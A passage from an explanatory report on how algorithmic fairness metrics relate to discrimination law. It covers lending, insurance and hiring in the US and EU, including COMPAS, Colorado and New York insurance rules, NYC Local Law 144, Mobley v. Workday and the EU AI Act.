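The best-known dispute over these metrics concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled high-risk. COMPAS had this disparity even though, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) explains, it was calibrated within each racial group.

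Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that such conflicts are usually unavoidable. Their version of equal error rates compares average scores. In credit, it requires both groups to have the same average predicted risk among people who would repay, and the same average among people who would default. The running example fails both requirements. The averages are 8.9 percent for white and 13.2 percent for Black applicants who would repay, and 20 percent for white and 25 percent for Black applicants who would default.

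A little algebra shows the problem. Let d be a group's default rate, x the average predicted risk of its members who would repay, and y the average for those who would default. If the model is calibrated, the group's average predicted risk equals its default rate:

d = (1 − d)x + dy, so d / (1 − d) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same for both groups, the default rates must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x is 0 and y is 1). In the running example, the default rates are 10 and 15 percent and the model makes mistakes, so no adjustment can satisfy both conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can't hold even approximately unless default rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to risk estimates made by loan officers as well as by algorithms.

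Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when groups default at different rates. If a lender approves 84 percent of good borrowers and 40 percent of defaulters in both groups, it will approve a smaller share of the group with the higher default rate. With equal error rates, the approval rates can match only if the lender approves defaulters as often as good borrowers, which would make the model useless. If 10 percent of white applicants and 15 percent of Black applicants would default, even a lender with perfect predictions would approve 90 percent of white applicants and 85 percent of Black applicants.

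### How a court might read the example

Assume that the loans are mortgages, so the Fair Housing Act still allows a disparate impact claim.

The model does not use protected characteristics as inputs, and people with the same score get the same decision. A disparate treatment claim would therefore be weak unless one of the model's variables is a proxy for a protected characteristic.

The approval ratio at the first step of a disparate impact claim is 0.75, but the lender could dispute which applicants should be compared. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) report in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that higher courts generally expect plaintiffs in credit cases to compare qualified applicants. The ratio is 0.79 among people who would repay and 1.00 among people the model rates as low-risk. The 1.00 ratio proves little because it controls for the model's score, which is itself in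 dispute.

The lender has a good argument at the second step. If it earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on a default, as in an earlier example, it averages a $700 profit on each low-risk loan and an $800 loss on each high-risk one. Calibration supports this argument by showing that the model does not exaggerate the risk of Black applicants as a group. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that a decision can be discriminatory in law even when the prediction behind it is true, because disparate impact doctrine may require the decision-maker to provide an alternative.

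The plaintiff can still win at the third step by showing that a less discriminatory model would meet the lender's needs. Suppose that records of on-time rent payments would split the high-risk applicants of each race into two halves, one with a default rate of 10 percent and the other with 50 percent. A lender that also approved the lower-risk half would make an average of $400 on each extra loan. It would approve 90 percent of white applicants and 80 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.89. Both the original model and the one that uses rent records are perfectly calibrated, so both would pass a calibration test, but the one that uses rent records is fairer and more profitable. A plaintiff who found it would have a strong case against the original.

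Now suppose the lender keeps the original model and closes the gap directly by approving half of the high-risk Black applicants, chosen at random, and no high-risk white applicants. It now approves 80 percent of each group, and about 84 percent of the people in each group who would repay. But this is disparate treatment, because the lender uses race to approve 400 Black applicants and refuse 1,600 white applicants with the same predicted risk.

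The change could also hurt Black borrowers later. Their default rate would rise from 5 to 11 percent, while the rate for white borrowers would stay at 5 percent. The textbook describes a company that hires from two groups at equal rates but selects carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The people it selects carelessly perform worse on average, so the company's own hiring process gives their group a bad record.

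Equalizing error rates raises the same legal problem. According to the textbook, a developer who does this by adjusting a finished score generally needs a different cut-off for each group, and sometimes must also make some decisions at random.

### What the metrics leave out

*On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) criticizes computer scientists for borrowing legal terms and changing their meaning. Disparate treatment usually depends on intent, which an algorithm doesn't have, so a court has to look at the intent of the people who built and used it.

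Leaving out the protected attribute doesn't guarantee that a model is lawful either. Xiang and Raji objected to a 2019 HUD proposal that would have protected housing algorithms from disparate impact claims if the algorithms used no protected variables or close proxies. A model without such variables can still cause a disparity, as the one in the running example does.

The law also considers the reason for a result, which a fairness metric does not measure. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) observes that employers have thrown out tests that failed the four-fifths rule, however objective the tests were. New Haven discarded its firefighters' exam results, which left every group with the same pass rate because nobody could pass. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court found that this was disparate treatment.

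A model's score is only part of how a company makes a decision. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* examined 15 American lawsuits, settlements, complaints and regulatory actions over algorithms. In one, rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a tenant-screening company whose score relied partly on credit scores. They alleged that the SafeRent score disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and misjudged people with housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord monthly rent. A credit score could predict very well who repays debts and still poorly predict whether a landlord will receive rent from a voucher holder. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders.

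Software that applies the four-fifths rule can label a ratio of 0.79 a failure and 0.81 a pass, but no court is bound by that threshold. The Supreme Court has also declined to say how many standard deviations prove discrimination. *Bridging Research Gaps* warns that machine-learning papers give the four-fifths rule too much weight, but it also mistakenly states that the Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Griggs*, which the Court decided in 1971, seven years before the federal guidelines adopted the rule.

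A lender can pass a fairness metric, which compares group averages, and still be liable for discriminating against one person. If an underwriter overrides the model to refuse one Black applicant because of race, the approval ratio barely changes, but the applicant has a disparate treatment claim. The EEOC brought a similar case against iTutor, whose recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant rejected under such a rule can show unequal treatment without comparing selection rates.

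Averages can also hide harm to people who belong to two groups. Xiang and Raji note that Black women have struggled to win discrimination cases unless they could show discrimination against Black people in general or women in general. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of four groups and approves 80 white women, 80 Black men, 60 white men and 60 Black women. Its approval rate is 70 percent for each race and each sex, so it passes a test for race and a test for sex, even though it approves Black women less often than white women or Black men.

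### Matching metrics to legal questions

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) warned that employment law might excuse most discriminatory algorithms. An employer can justify a practice by showing that it predicts job performance, and data mining is designed to find predictive patterns. Some of those patterns reflect past prejudice, but a plaintiff may have no practical way to prove that they are spurious. On this view, a model could be lawful even if it failed every test of equal selection rates.

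Average credit scores, for example, differ by race, but Kumar and colleagues knew of no successful disparate impact challenge to them as of 2022. In a 2007 study, the Federal Reserve Board acknowledged that credit scores had a "differential effect" on groups but concluded that they did not have a disparate impact. It reasoned that credit characteristics still predicted default when it controlled for demographics. This is evidence against the claim that the scores are merely proxies for race, but it doesn't show whether another score would predict default as well with a smaller gap between racial groups.

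Later research has made the third step more important. If many equally accurate models exist, as Black, Koepke and colleagues argue, accuracy doesn't justify choosing the one with the largest disparity. Laufer and colleagues describe a less discriminatory model as evidence that the harm was avoidable. Plaintiffs who can get the data to build such a model can use it to answer the problem Barocas and Selbst identified.

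Kumar and colleagues compared the main fairness metrics with US credit law. They concluded that none can exactly capture whether a decision is illegal, but that many could be useful evidence. The table draws mainly on their analysis.

| Metric | Legal question it can help answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No protected inputs or proxies | Disparate treatment | Harmless-looking inputs can combine into a proxy |
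| Equal selection rates | Disparate impact, step 1 | Ignores differences in applicants' qualifications |
| Equal approval of people who would repay | Disparate impact, step 1, if the court compares qualified applicants | The lender doesn't know who among the rejected would have repaid |
| Calibration | Disparate impact, step 2 | Can coexist with a large approval gap |
| Equal decisions for similar people | Disparate treatment | Someone must decide which similarities count |
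| Causal estimates of the effect of race | Whether a decision was made "because of" race | Depends on assumptions that data can't confirm |

Any bias in the lender's records also affects the metrics based on repayment. None of the metrics is enough on its own for the third step, because that step requires a comparison with another model.

*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) found that few scholars had tried to turn legal doctrines into measurable criteria. The paper studies laws against unfair, deceptive or abusive business practices, which could be another way to challenge a discriminatory model.

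### Why lawyers still need the numbers

A plaintiff can rarely get past the first step without statistics, and a lender can't look for a fairer model without measuring fairness. Despite their criticism, Xiang and Raji think discrimination should be easier to measure in an algorithm than in human decisions. A reviewer can run the same applicants through a model twice, which isn't possible with a loan officer.

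Enforcement cases have used several kinds of metric. The Federal Trade Commission's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was partly about unequal error rates. The chain's facial recognition system falsely matched customers to suspected shoplifters, and was especially likely to do so for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to meet something close to a selection-rate test. It had to build a system to narrow differences in sex and estimated race or ethnicity between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it. Meta was legally required to meet the metric because it had agreed to do so in the settlement, and other advertisers had no such duty.

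### How to pass without becoming fairer

The lender in the running example could publish only its calibration results and call the model fair. Defenses against such selective reporting are still at an early stage, according to *Fairness Hacking*.

A lender can also raise its approval ratio by changing who applies. Suppose it advertises to high-risk white consumers, receives 2,000 more applications and refuses them all. The white approval rate falls from 80 to 64 percent, and the approval ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The lender now passes even the stricter 0.90 threshold without approving any more Black applicants.

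Metrics can mislead honest reviewers too. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall ran the tests described earlier on the German credit data, census income data and Boston mortgage data. The table gives the percentage-point gap between men and women in favorable predictions.

| Model type | German credit, average of ten divisions | German credit, one division | Income, California | Same model, Tennessee |
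|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 8.9 | 6.3 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 9.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 8.6 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 8.1 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

On the German data, logistic regression had the largest average gap but almost no gap on one random split of the data. Because the dataset and the differences between the averages are both small, the experiment is better evidence that the measurement is unreliable than that one model type is worse.

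The ranking of models can also change when the population does. For the income results, the researchers trained and tested the models in California, then applied them to people in Tennessee. One model, a support vector machine, had the smallest gap in California but the third smallest in Tennessee.

*One Model Many Scores* (2023) also shows that the same model can get very different fairness scores depending on how it is evaluated. It recommends a "multiverse analysis," in which the developer tries many combinations of reasonable choices and examines the full range of results. In the running example, the developer could vary the cut-off, the comparison group and the treatment of incomplete applications. If the ratio stays below 0.90 in nearly every version, the lender can't plausibly blame the disparity on how the model was evaluated.

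Black, Gillis and Hall point out that courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not due to chance. They argue that a company claiming its model is fair should face similar scrutiny, and should at least report confidence intervals for its fairness results as it would for accuracy. They also support "discrimination stress tests," in which a regulator runs a lender's model on a hypothetical population the lender has not seen. The regulator would have to keep changing the population, because developers could learn to pass even a secret test if it were reused.

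## What must insurers, employers and European lenders show?

Few rules outside lending require a company to measure how a model affects different groups. As of early December 2026, none of the rules covered here sets a figure that a model must reach to be lawful. New York City employers must publish results for their hiring tools but may keep using a tool whose results are bad. New York State expects insurers to search for less discriminatory models. Colorado requires insurers to run an anti-discrimination program but has never adopted the testing rules meant to accompany it. The European Union's main requirements for credit and insurance models will not apply until December 2027.

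### Unfair discrimination in insurance

American states regulate most insurance, and their laws have long banned "unfair discrimination". Traditionally, this means charging different prices to people who pose the same risk. An insurer defends a price by showing that it reflects expected claims and costs.

Suppose a car insurer charges more to drivers with low credit scores, and those drivers file enough extra claims to account for the higher price. Black drivers have lower scores on average, so they pay more on average. Under the traditional insurance rule, the price is fair because it matches the risk. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff could still win by showing that another variable, such as annual mileage, would predict claims equally well and produce a smaller racial gap in prices.

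The insurance rule can also cover conduct that a disparate impact claim would not. If an insurer charges loyal customers more because they rarely shop around, two drivers with the same risk pay different prices. A regulator can treat that as unfair discrimination even if no protected group is worse off.

Many states also forbid insurers to use proxies for protected characteristics intentionally, according to the American Academy of Actuaries.

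### Colorado's insurance law

In 2021, Colorado passed SB 21-169, which covers insurers' use of outside data such as credit scores, purchasing habits and education, and of models that rely on such data. The law's definition, in Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers’ use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), treats the use of such data as unfair discrimination if three things are true:

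- The data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or disability.
- Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
- The harm to the group is greater than the insurer's losses, underwriting costs and similar factors can reasonably explain.

In an invented example, an insurer's average claims are $500 for group A and $550 for group B, and its average premiums are $700 and $840. Group B's claims are 10 percent higher, but its premiums are 20 percent higher. If premiums were proportional to claims, group B's average premium would be $770, so half of the $140 gap has no basis in claims.

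Like disparate impact, this definition does not require intent. But it measures fairness against the insurer's costs and has no separate step for considering less discriminatory alternatives, so an insurer whose price gap matched its losses would have a strong defense even if a fairer model existed.

The law left the details to the state's insurance commissioner. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) has applied since October 15, 2025 to life insurers, private car insurers and health plans that use outside data. An earlier version covered only life insurers. The law protects nine characteristics, including religion and sexual orientation, but the regulation requires a program designed to detect unfair discrimination based only on race.

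The board of directors or one of its committees must oversee the program. The insurer also needs a governance group with members from departments such as legal, compliance, underwriting and data science. It must keep an inventory of its data sources and models, record why it changed any of them, monitor their performance and review the whole program every year. If it buys a model from a vendor, it remains responsible for all of this.

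Every year, the insurer sends the state a report of no more than ten pages, signed by an officer who attests that the company complies. If no officer can attest to this, the insurer must submit a corrective action plan. Penalties include fines and loss of license. American lenders do not have to certify their fair lending programs every year.

Insurers also get more secrecy than lenders do. The statute makes material the state obtains confidential, and private plaintiffs can't subpoena it or use it in court, though the commissioner may use it in an enforcement case. This should weaken the usual legal argument against testing, which is that plaintiffs will use a bad result as evidence. However, the protection covers documents in the state's possession or control, so a plaintiff might still argue for access to the insurer's own copies.

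### The thresholds Colorado proposed

Colorado's governance rule requires insurers to describe the tests they run under the state's testing requirements, but the state has no such requirements. Its draft testing regulation for life insurers was unusually specific. Colorado released the draft on September 27, 2023, according to Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023).

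Under Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, an insurer would have estimated each applicant's race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that also uses first names. It would then have run these tests every year:

1. **Approvals.** A regression estimates how much less often the insurer approves Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants than white ones. It may control for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. The insurer must investigate a gap that is statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points.
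2. **Premiums.** A similar regression compares the price per $1,000 of coverage. The insurer must investigate if the difference is statistically significant and a group's price is at least 5 percent above the average for all policies.
3. **Variables.** If either test finds a large enough gap, the insurer runs the regression on all its variables, once without race and once with it. If the coefficient of any outside variable changes, the draft deems that variable unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must correct the problem.

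The 5-point threshold can be stricter or looser than the adverse impact ratio of 0.90 that many lenders use. With approval rates of 90 and 84 percent, the gap is 6 points and the insurer must investigate, although the ratio of 0.93 is above 0.90. With rates of 30 and 26 percent, the gap is only 4 points, but the ratio of 0.87 is below 0.90.

The third test has more serious problems. It sets no minimum size for the change in a coefficient, and in real data nearly every coefficient will change at least slightly. For approvals, the draft requires logistic regression, whose coefficients can change when the analyst adds any useful predictor, even one unrelated to the other variables. A variable with no link to race could therefore fail the test.

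It also leaves out half of the statute's definition. The regressions model the insurer's decisions without comparing them with deaths or claims, so they can't show whether a gap exceeds what the risk would justify.

Colorado has not adopted the draft. In a bulletin issued in October 2024 and reissued on June 10, 2026, the state told insurers that their annual reports need not describe any quantitative testing until it adopts standards (ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). An officer can therefore sign the annual report without the insurer giving the state any approval rates by race.

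### New York's search for alternatives

New York's insurance regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has come closest to adopting the lending approach. Its Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued on July 11, 2024, covers the use of AI systems or outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing for every type of insurance.

Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) sets out the assessment expected of insurers. An insurer first checks for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated people. If it finds such an effect, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is no such explanation, it should change the model and start again. Even if there is, it should search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would "reasonably meet" its business needs, adopt any it finds, and then test again.

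New York expects an insurer to look for a fairer model itself and, if it finds none, to repeat the search at least once a year. A lender in a disparate impact case, by contrast, can wait for the plaintiff to propose one. New York's approach resembles the duty to search that Black, Koepke and colleagues proposed for American discrimination law generally.

The department suggests measures including the adverse impact ratio, the standardized mean difference and the z-test, but leaves the thresholds to insurers. Insurers should test before release, at least once a year after that, and after any material change. They don't have to collect data on race, and can use data they already have or infer race with accepted statistical methods. Debevoise expects this to limit testing in practice mostly to race and perhaps sex.

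Insurers may be able to argue about what counts as a proxy. The department wants them to check whether outside data correlates with a protected characteristic and, if it does, whether a legitimate business necessity requires using it. Debevoise reads this as aimed at variables that predict risk largely because of that correlation, which would cover fewer variables than a test of correlation alone.

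The department sees the test records only if it asks for them. Customers get a notice naming the specific source behind an unfavorable decision and can request the data that led to it, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). An insurer can't justify a vague notice by pointing to a vendor's trade secrets. It also can't rely solely on a vendor's claim that a model does not discriminate, and its contract should give it audit rights where possible.

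The department can use a circular letter to explain how it interprets the state's existing bans on discrimination, but the letter does not change the law. To punish an insurer, the department would have to prove that the insurer violated those bans. Courts have given the department's interpretations some deference.

### The commissioners' bulletin and examination tool

Most other states have less specific guidance, if any. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, published a model bulletin in December 2023 that states can adopt. Washington, D.C. and 12 states had adopted it by mid-2024, and the number of states had risen to 23 by early 2026 (Mills, 2026, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*). Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written program for AI and encourage them to test for unfair discrimination,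 but they do not prescribe a test.

The NAIC is developing a way to check those programs. In March 2026, twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began a pilot of its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for insurers (Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026)). Regulators can start with general questions about an insurer's use of AI, then ask detailed ones about governance, models and data. They use the tool in market conduct and financial examinations, among other settings (NAIC (2026)). They rely on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential.

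The tool is still changing. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was widening the pilot's scope. Under the summer timetable described by Coverager (2026), a revised version would open for comment in September, and a later version might be ready for adoption in November.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes a shift from insurers setting out AI governance in policy manuals to regulators examining it. Lenders tested their models mainly because examiners asked about them, so the tool could have more effect than the bulletin did. But insurers may respond to a questionnaire about governance only by producing more governance documents. The tool's effect on discrimination will depend on whether examiners ask for results by race and object to bad ones.

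### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, sets the clearest testing duty in hiring. An employer or employment agency may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

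The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women:

Impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. The city requires no figures on age or disability.

Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can make a tool look fairer than it is in use. Suppose two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the overall median, so the audit would report an impact ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5 percent of all candidates, the ratio is about 0.66.

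The law doesn't require any particular ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a disparate impact claim under another law. The city can fine employers up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but only for failing to audit, publish or notify.

### Who complies with the New York City law

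In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Less than 5 percent of the employers had published an audit, but this doesn't show that the other 373 broke the law.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A company whose recruiters give an algorithm's score the same weight as a résumé could therefore decide that it needs no audit. An outsider looking at the company's website can't tell whether it has made that decision, has no such tool or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

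The State Comptroller found similar problems with enforcement in a December 2025 audit. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential noncompliance, while the city agency responsible had found one (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). They called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the agency's handling of complaints (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The agency had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit (Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025)). Complaints are a weak safeguard here because candidates who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain about it.

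The city agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers can therefore expect stricter enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Testing as evidence in California

Under California employment regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025, a court or agency deciding a discrimination claim or defense can consider anti-bias testing, or the lack of it. It can look at the quality, recency and scope of the testing, the results, and the employer's response. California does not require employers to audit their hiring tools, but they must keep data from their automated systems for four years.

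The regulations weaken the legal case for not testing, because a plaintiff can now cite a lack of testing. But the regulations don't define good testing or guarantee that it will defeat a claim.

Illinois addresses discriminatory results more directly. Amendments to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 1, 2026, prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

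### *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers usually buy hiring software, so much of the evidence about its fairness comes from vendors. The leading case on vendors' liability is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in 2023. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and received no offers. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

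In July 2024, the court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to proceed. Workday had argued that it was not the employer. The court held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates part of the hiring decision to it. It found that Mobley had plausibly alleged this by describing software that recommends some candidates and rejects others. A company that sells a spreadsheet would not be an agent in this sense, because the employer would still make the decisions.

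In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can present more evidence on this after the parties exchange information, so the decision is preliminary. Mobley's separate request for class certification was still pending in February 2026, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

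Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view but that a 2017 decision by the California court did not. Workday said the 2017 decision was no longer valid after *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling against deferring to agencies. The court refused to dismiss the claim.

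Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* describes a later ruling that dismissed one plaintiff's race claim but kept the allegation that Workday's software picks up signs of illness, such as medical leave. The surviving claims concern race, sex, age and disability, according to Maynard Nexsen. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

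The case gives vendors a reason to test their products, since they may have to defend them in court, but it doesn't relieve employers of responsibility. Fisher Phillips warns employers that a vendor's tool can expose them to liability if it disproportionately rejects members of a protected group.

A vendor's assurance can be accurate and still not apply to a particular employer. Suppose a vendor has two customers, each with equal numbers of male and female applicants:

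| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 400 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Small employer | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 480 of 1,200 | 440 of 1,200 | 0.92 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.92 even though the small employer has a serious disparity. New York City's rules partly address this. An employer that has already used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor its own data. The audit can still report only the combined ratio, so an employer should ask for its own figures.

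### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado also passed a broader law in 2024, SB 24-205, which would have covered lending, insurance, employment and other fields. It would have made developers and users of high-risk AI take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required risk management programs and impact assessments. The law never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, two months before it was due to start (Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

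On May 14, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law removes the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the impact assessments (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Companies must instead tell consumers when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, and give them more information if the decision is unfavorable. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

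The state's existing discrimination laws still apply to automated decisions (DLA Piper, 2026). A company that would have needed an impact assessment under the 2024 law can still be liable for discrimination, but the new law doesn't require it to check for discrimination in advance. The state's separate rules for insurers remain in force.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if companies use it to assess people's creditworthiness, to price life or health insurance, or to recruit and manage workers. This category does not include car or home insurance pricing. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's term for a user. A company that sells credit scoring systems also has direct duties, whereas American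 fair lending law applies to such companies mainly through their customers.

A provider must do the following, among other things:

- **Manage risks.** It must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing so while the system is in use.
- **Examine its data.** It must check the training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.
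- **Document the system.** The technical file must include the measures used to assess accuracy and potentially discriminatory impacts, and the system's accuracy for specific groups.

Banks and life and health insurers that use these systems must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. They have to describe who could be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. They then notify the national authority that supervises the market. Private employers generally don't have to do this assessment, but they must tell workers about high-risk systems used on them.

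The Act sets no maximum approval gap and requires no particular fairness metric. Providers of credit, insurance and hiring systems generally check their own compliance. Authorities can demand the documents, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Bodies that enforce equality law can also request documents, which could help them investigate a lender when rejected applicants know only their own results.

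Amendments adopted in summer 2026 postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). Cooley confirms that the delay covers employment, credit and insurance. The Act exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterward. A lender with a credit model in place by then could avoid most of the duties until it significantly changes the model's design.

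The amendments also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of such data, so many European lenders can't measure differences in approval rates between ethnic groups. Even with the wider legal basis, companies that never collected the data still lack it. Lenders also can't readily use BISG, the American solution, because it relies on census tables that most EU countries have no equivalent for.

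### The draft standard on bias

European standards bodies are still developing prEN 18283, a technical standard on managing bias in AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The German standards body, DIN, dates the latest draft November 2026 in *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026). A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

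The draft's scope includes bias that the provider and deployer consider unwanted "according to their specification of the AI system", so companies have considerable influence over what they must look for. If a lender's specification mentioned only differences by sex, the lender might follow the standard without examining differences by ethnicity. It would still be liable under equality law for any unlawful ethnic discrimination, because the presumption applies only to the AI Act.

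*Standardised bias?* questions whether standards bodies can settle such matters at all, and whether they have the legitimacy to make decisions about fundamental rights.

### Proving indirect discrimination in Europe

EU equality law already applies to credit models, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Its closest equivalent to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule only if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an "appropriate and necessary" means of achieving it. EU directives cover race and sex in both employment and services such as credit. They cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment, though many member states go further.

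Companies bear a heavier burden of proof in Europe than in the United States. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that its practice was necessary, which normally includes showing that less harmful means would not have worked. In the United States, the plaintiff usually has to prove that an alternative exists. In the earlier example, rent records made a mortgage model both fairer and more profitable. A European lender would have to explain why it hadn't used them.

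Predictive accuracy doesn't excuse direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment. The EU's Court of Justice ended sex-based insurance premiums from December 2012, even though insurers could show that men and women had different risks. In 2018, a Finnish tribunal applied similar reasoning to Svea Ekonomi, a lender that had refused credit to a man with no record of default. Its scoring system used applicants' sex, age, first language and place of residence. The tribunal found discrimination because the lender had judged him by statistics about other people rather than his own finances, and it backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

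Indirect discrimination is harder to reduce to a test. The British case *Seymour-Smith* concerned a rule that employees needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met the requirement, a ratio of 0.89. In 1999, the Court of Justice thought this gap did not appear large enough, but left the decision to the British courts and suggested that a smaller gap might count if it persisted. The following year, Britain's highest court decided the same figures did show a considerable disadvantage, but held that the rule was justified.

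A claimant may not need statistics. In a 2015 case, an electricity company had installed its meters at least 6 m above the ground in a mostly Roma district in Bulgaria, but at about eye level elsewhere. The Court of Justice could assess the possible discrimination from the practice itself.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) use this case law to argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that software can't apply the European test by itself. A judge has to decide which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage must be to count, what evidence is acceptable and whether the practice is justified. The Court of Justice has not set consistent rules for these decisions, and they depend on the circumstances. Judges have often relied on common sense, which works for a visible practice like the high meters. But an algorithm can disadvantage people through combinations of variables that neither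 they nor a judge would notice.

Their proposed solution is a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, which companies would report and judges would interpret. For a protected group, it starts from:

DD = the group's share of rejected applicants − its share of accepted applicants

The analyst then calculates DD separately for each set of applicants with similar characteristics and averages the results, weighting each result by the number of applicants in the set. In the running example, Black applicants make up 33.3 percent of rejections and 15.8 percent of approvals, so DD is 17.5 points. But DD is zero within both the high and low credit score bands used earlier.

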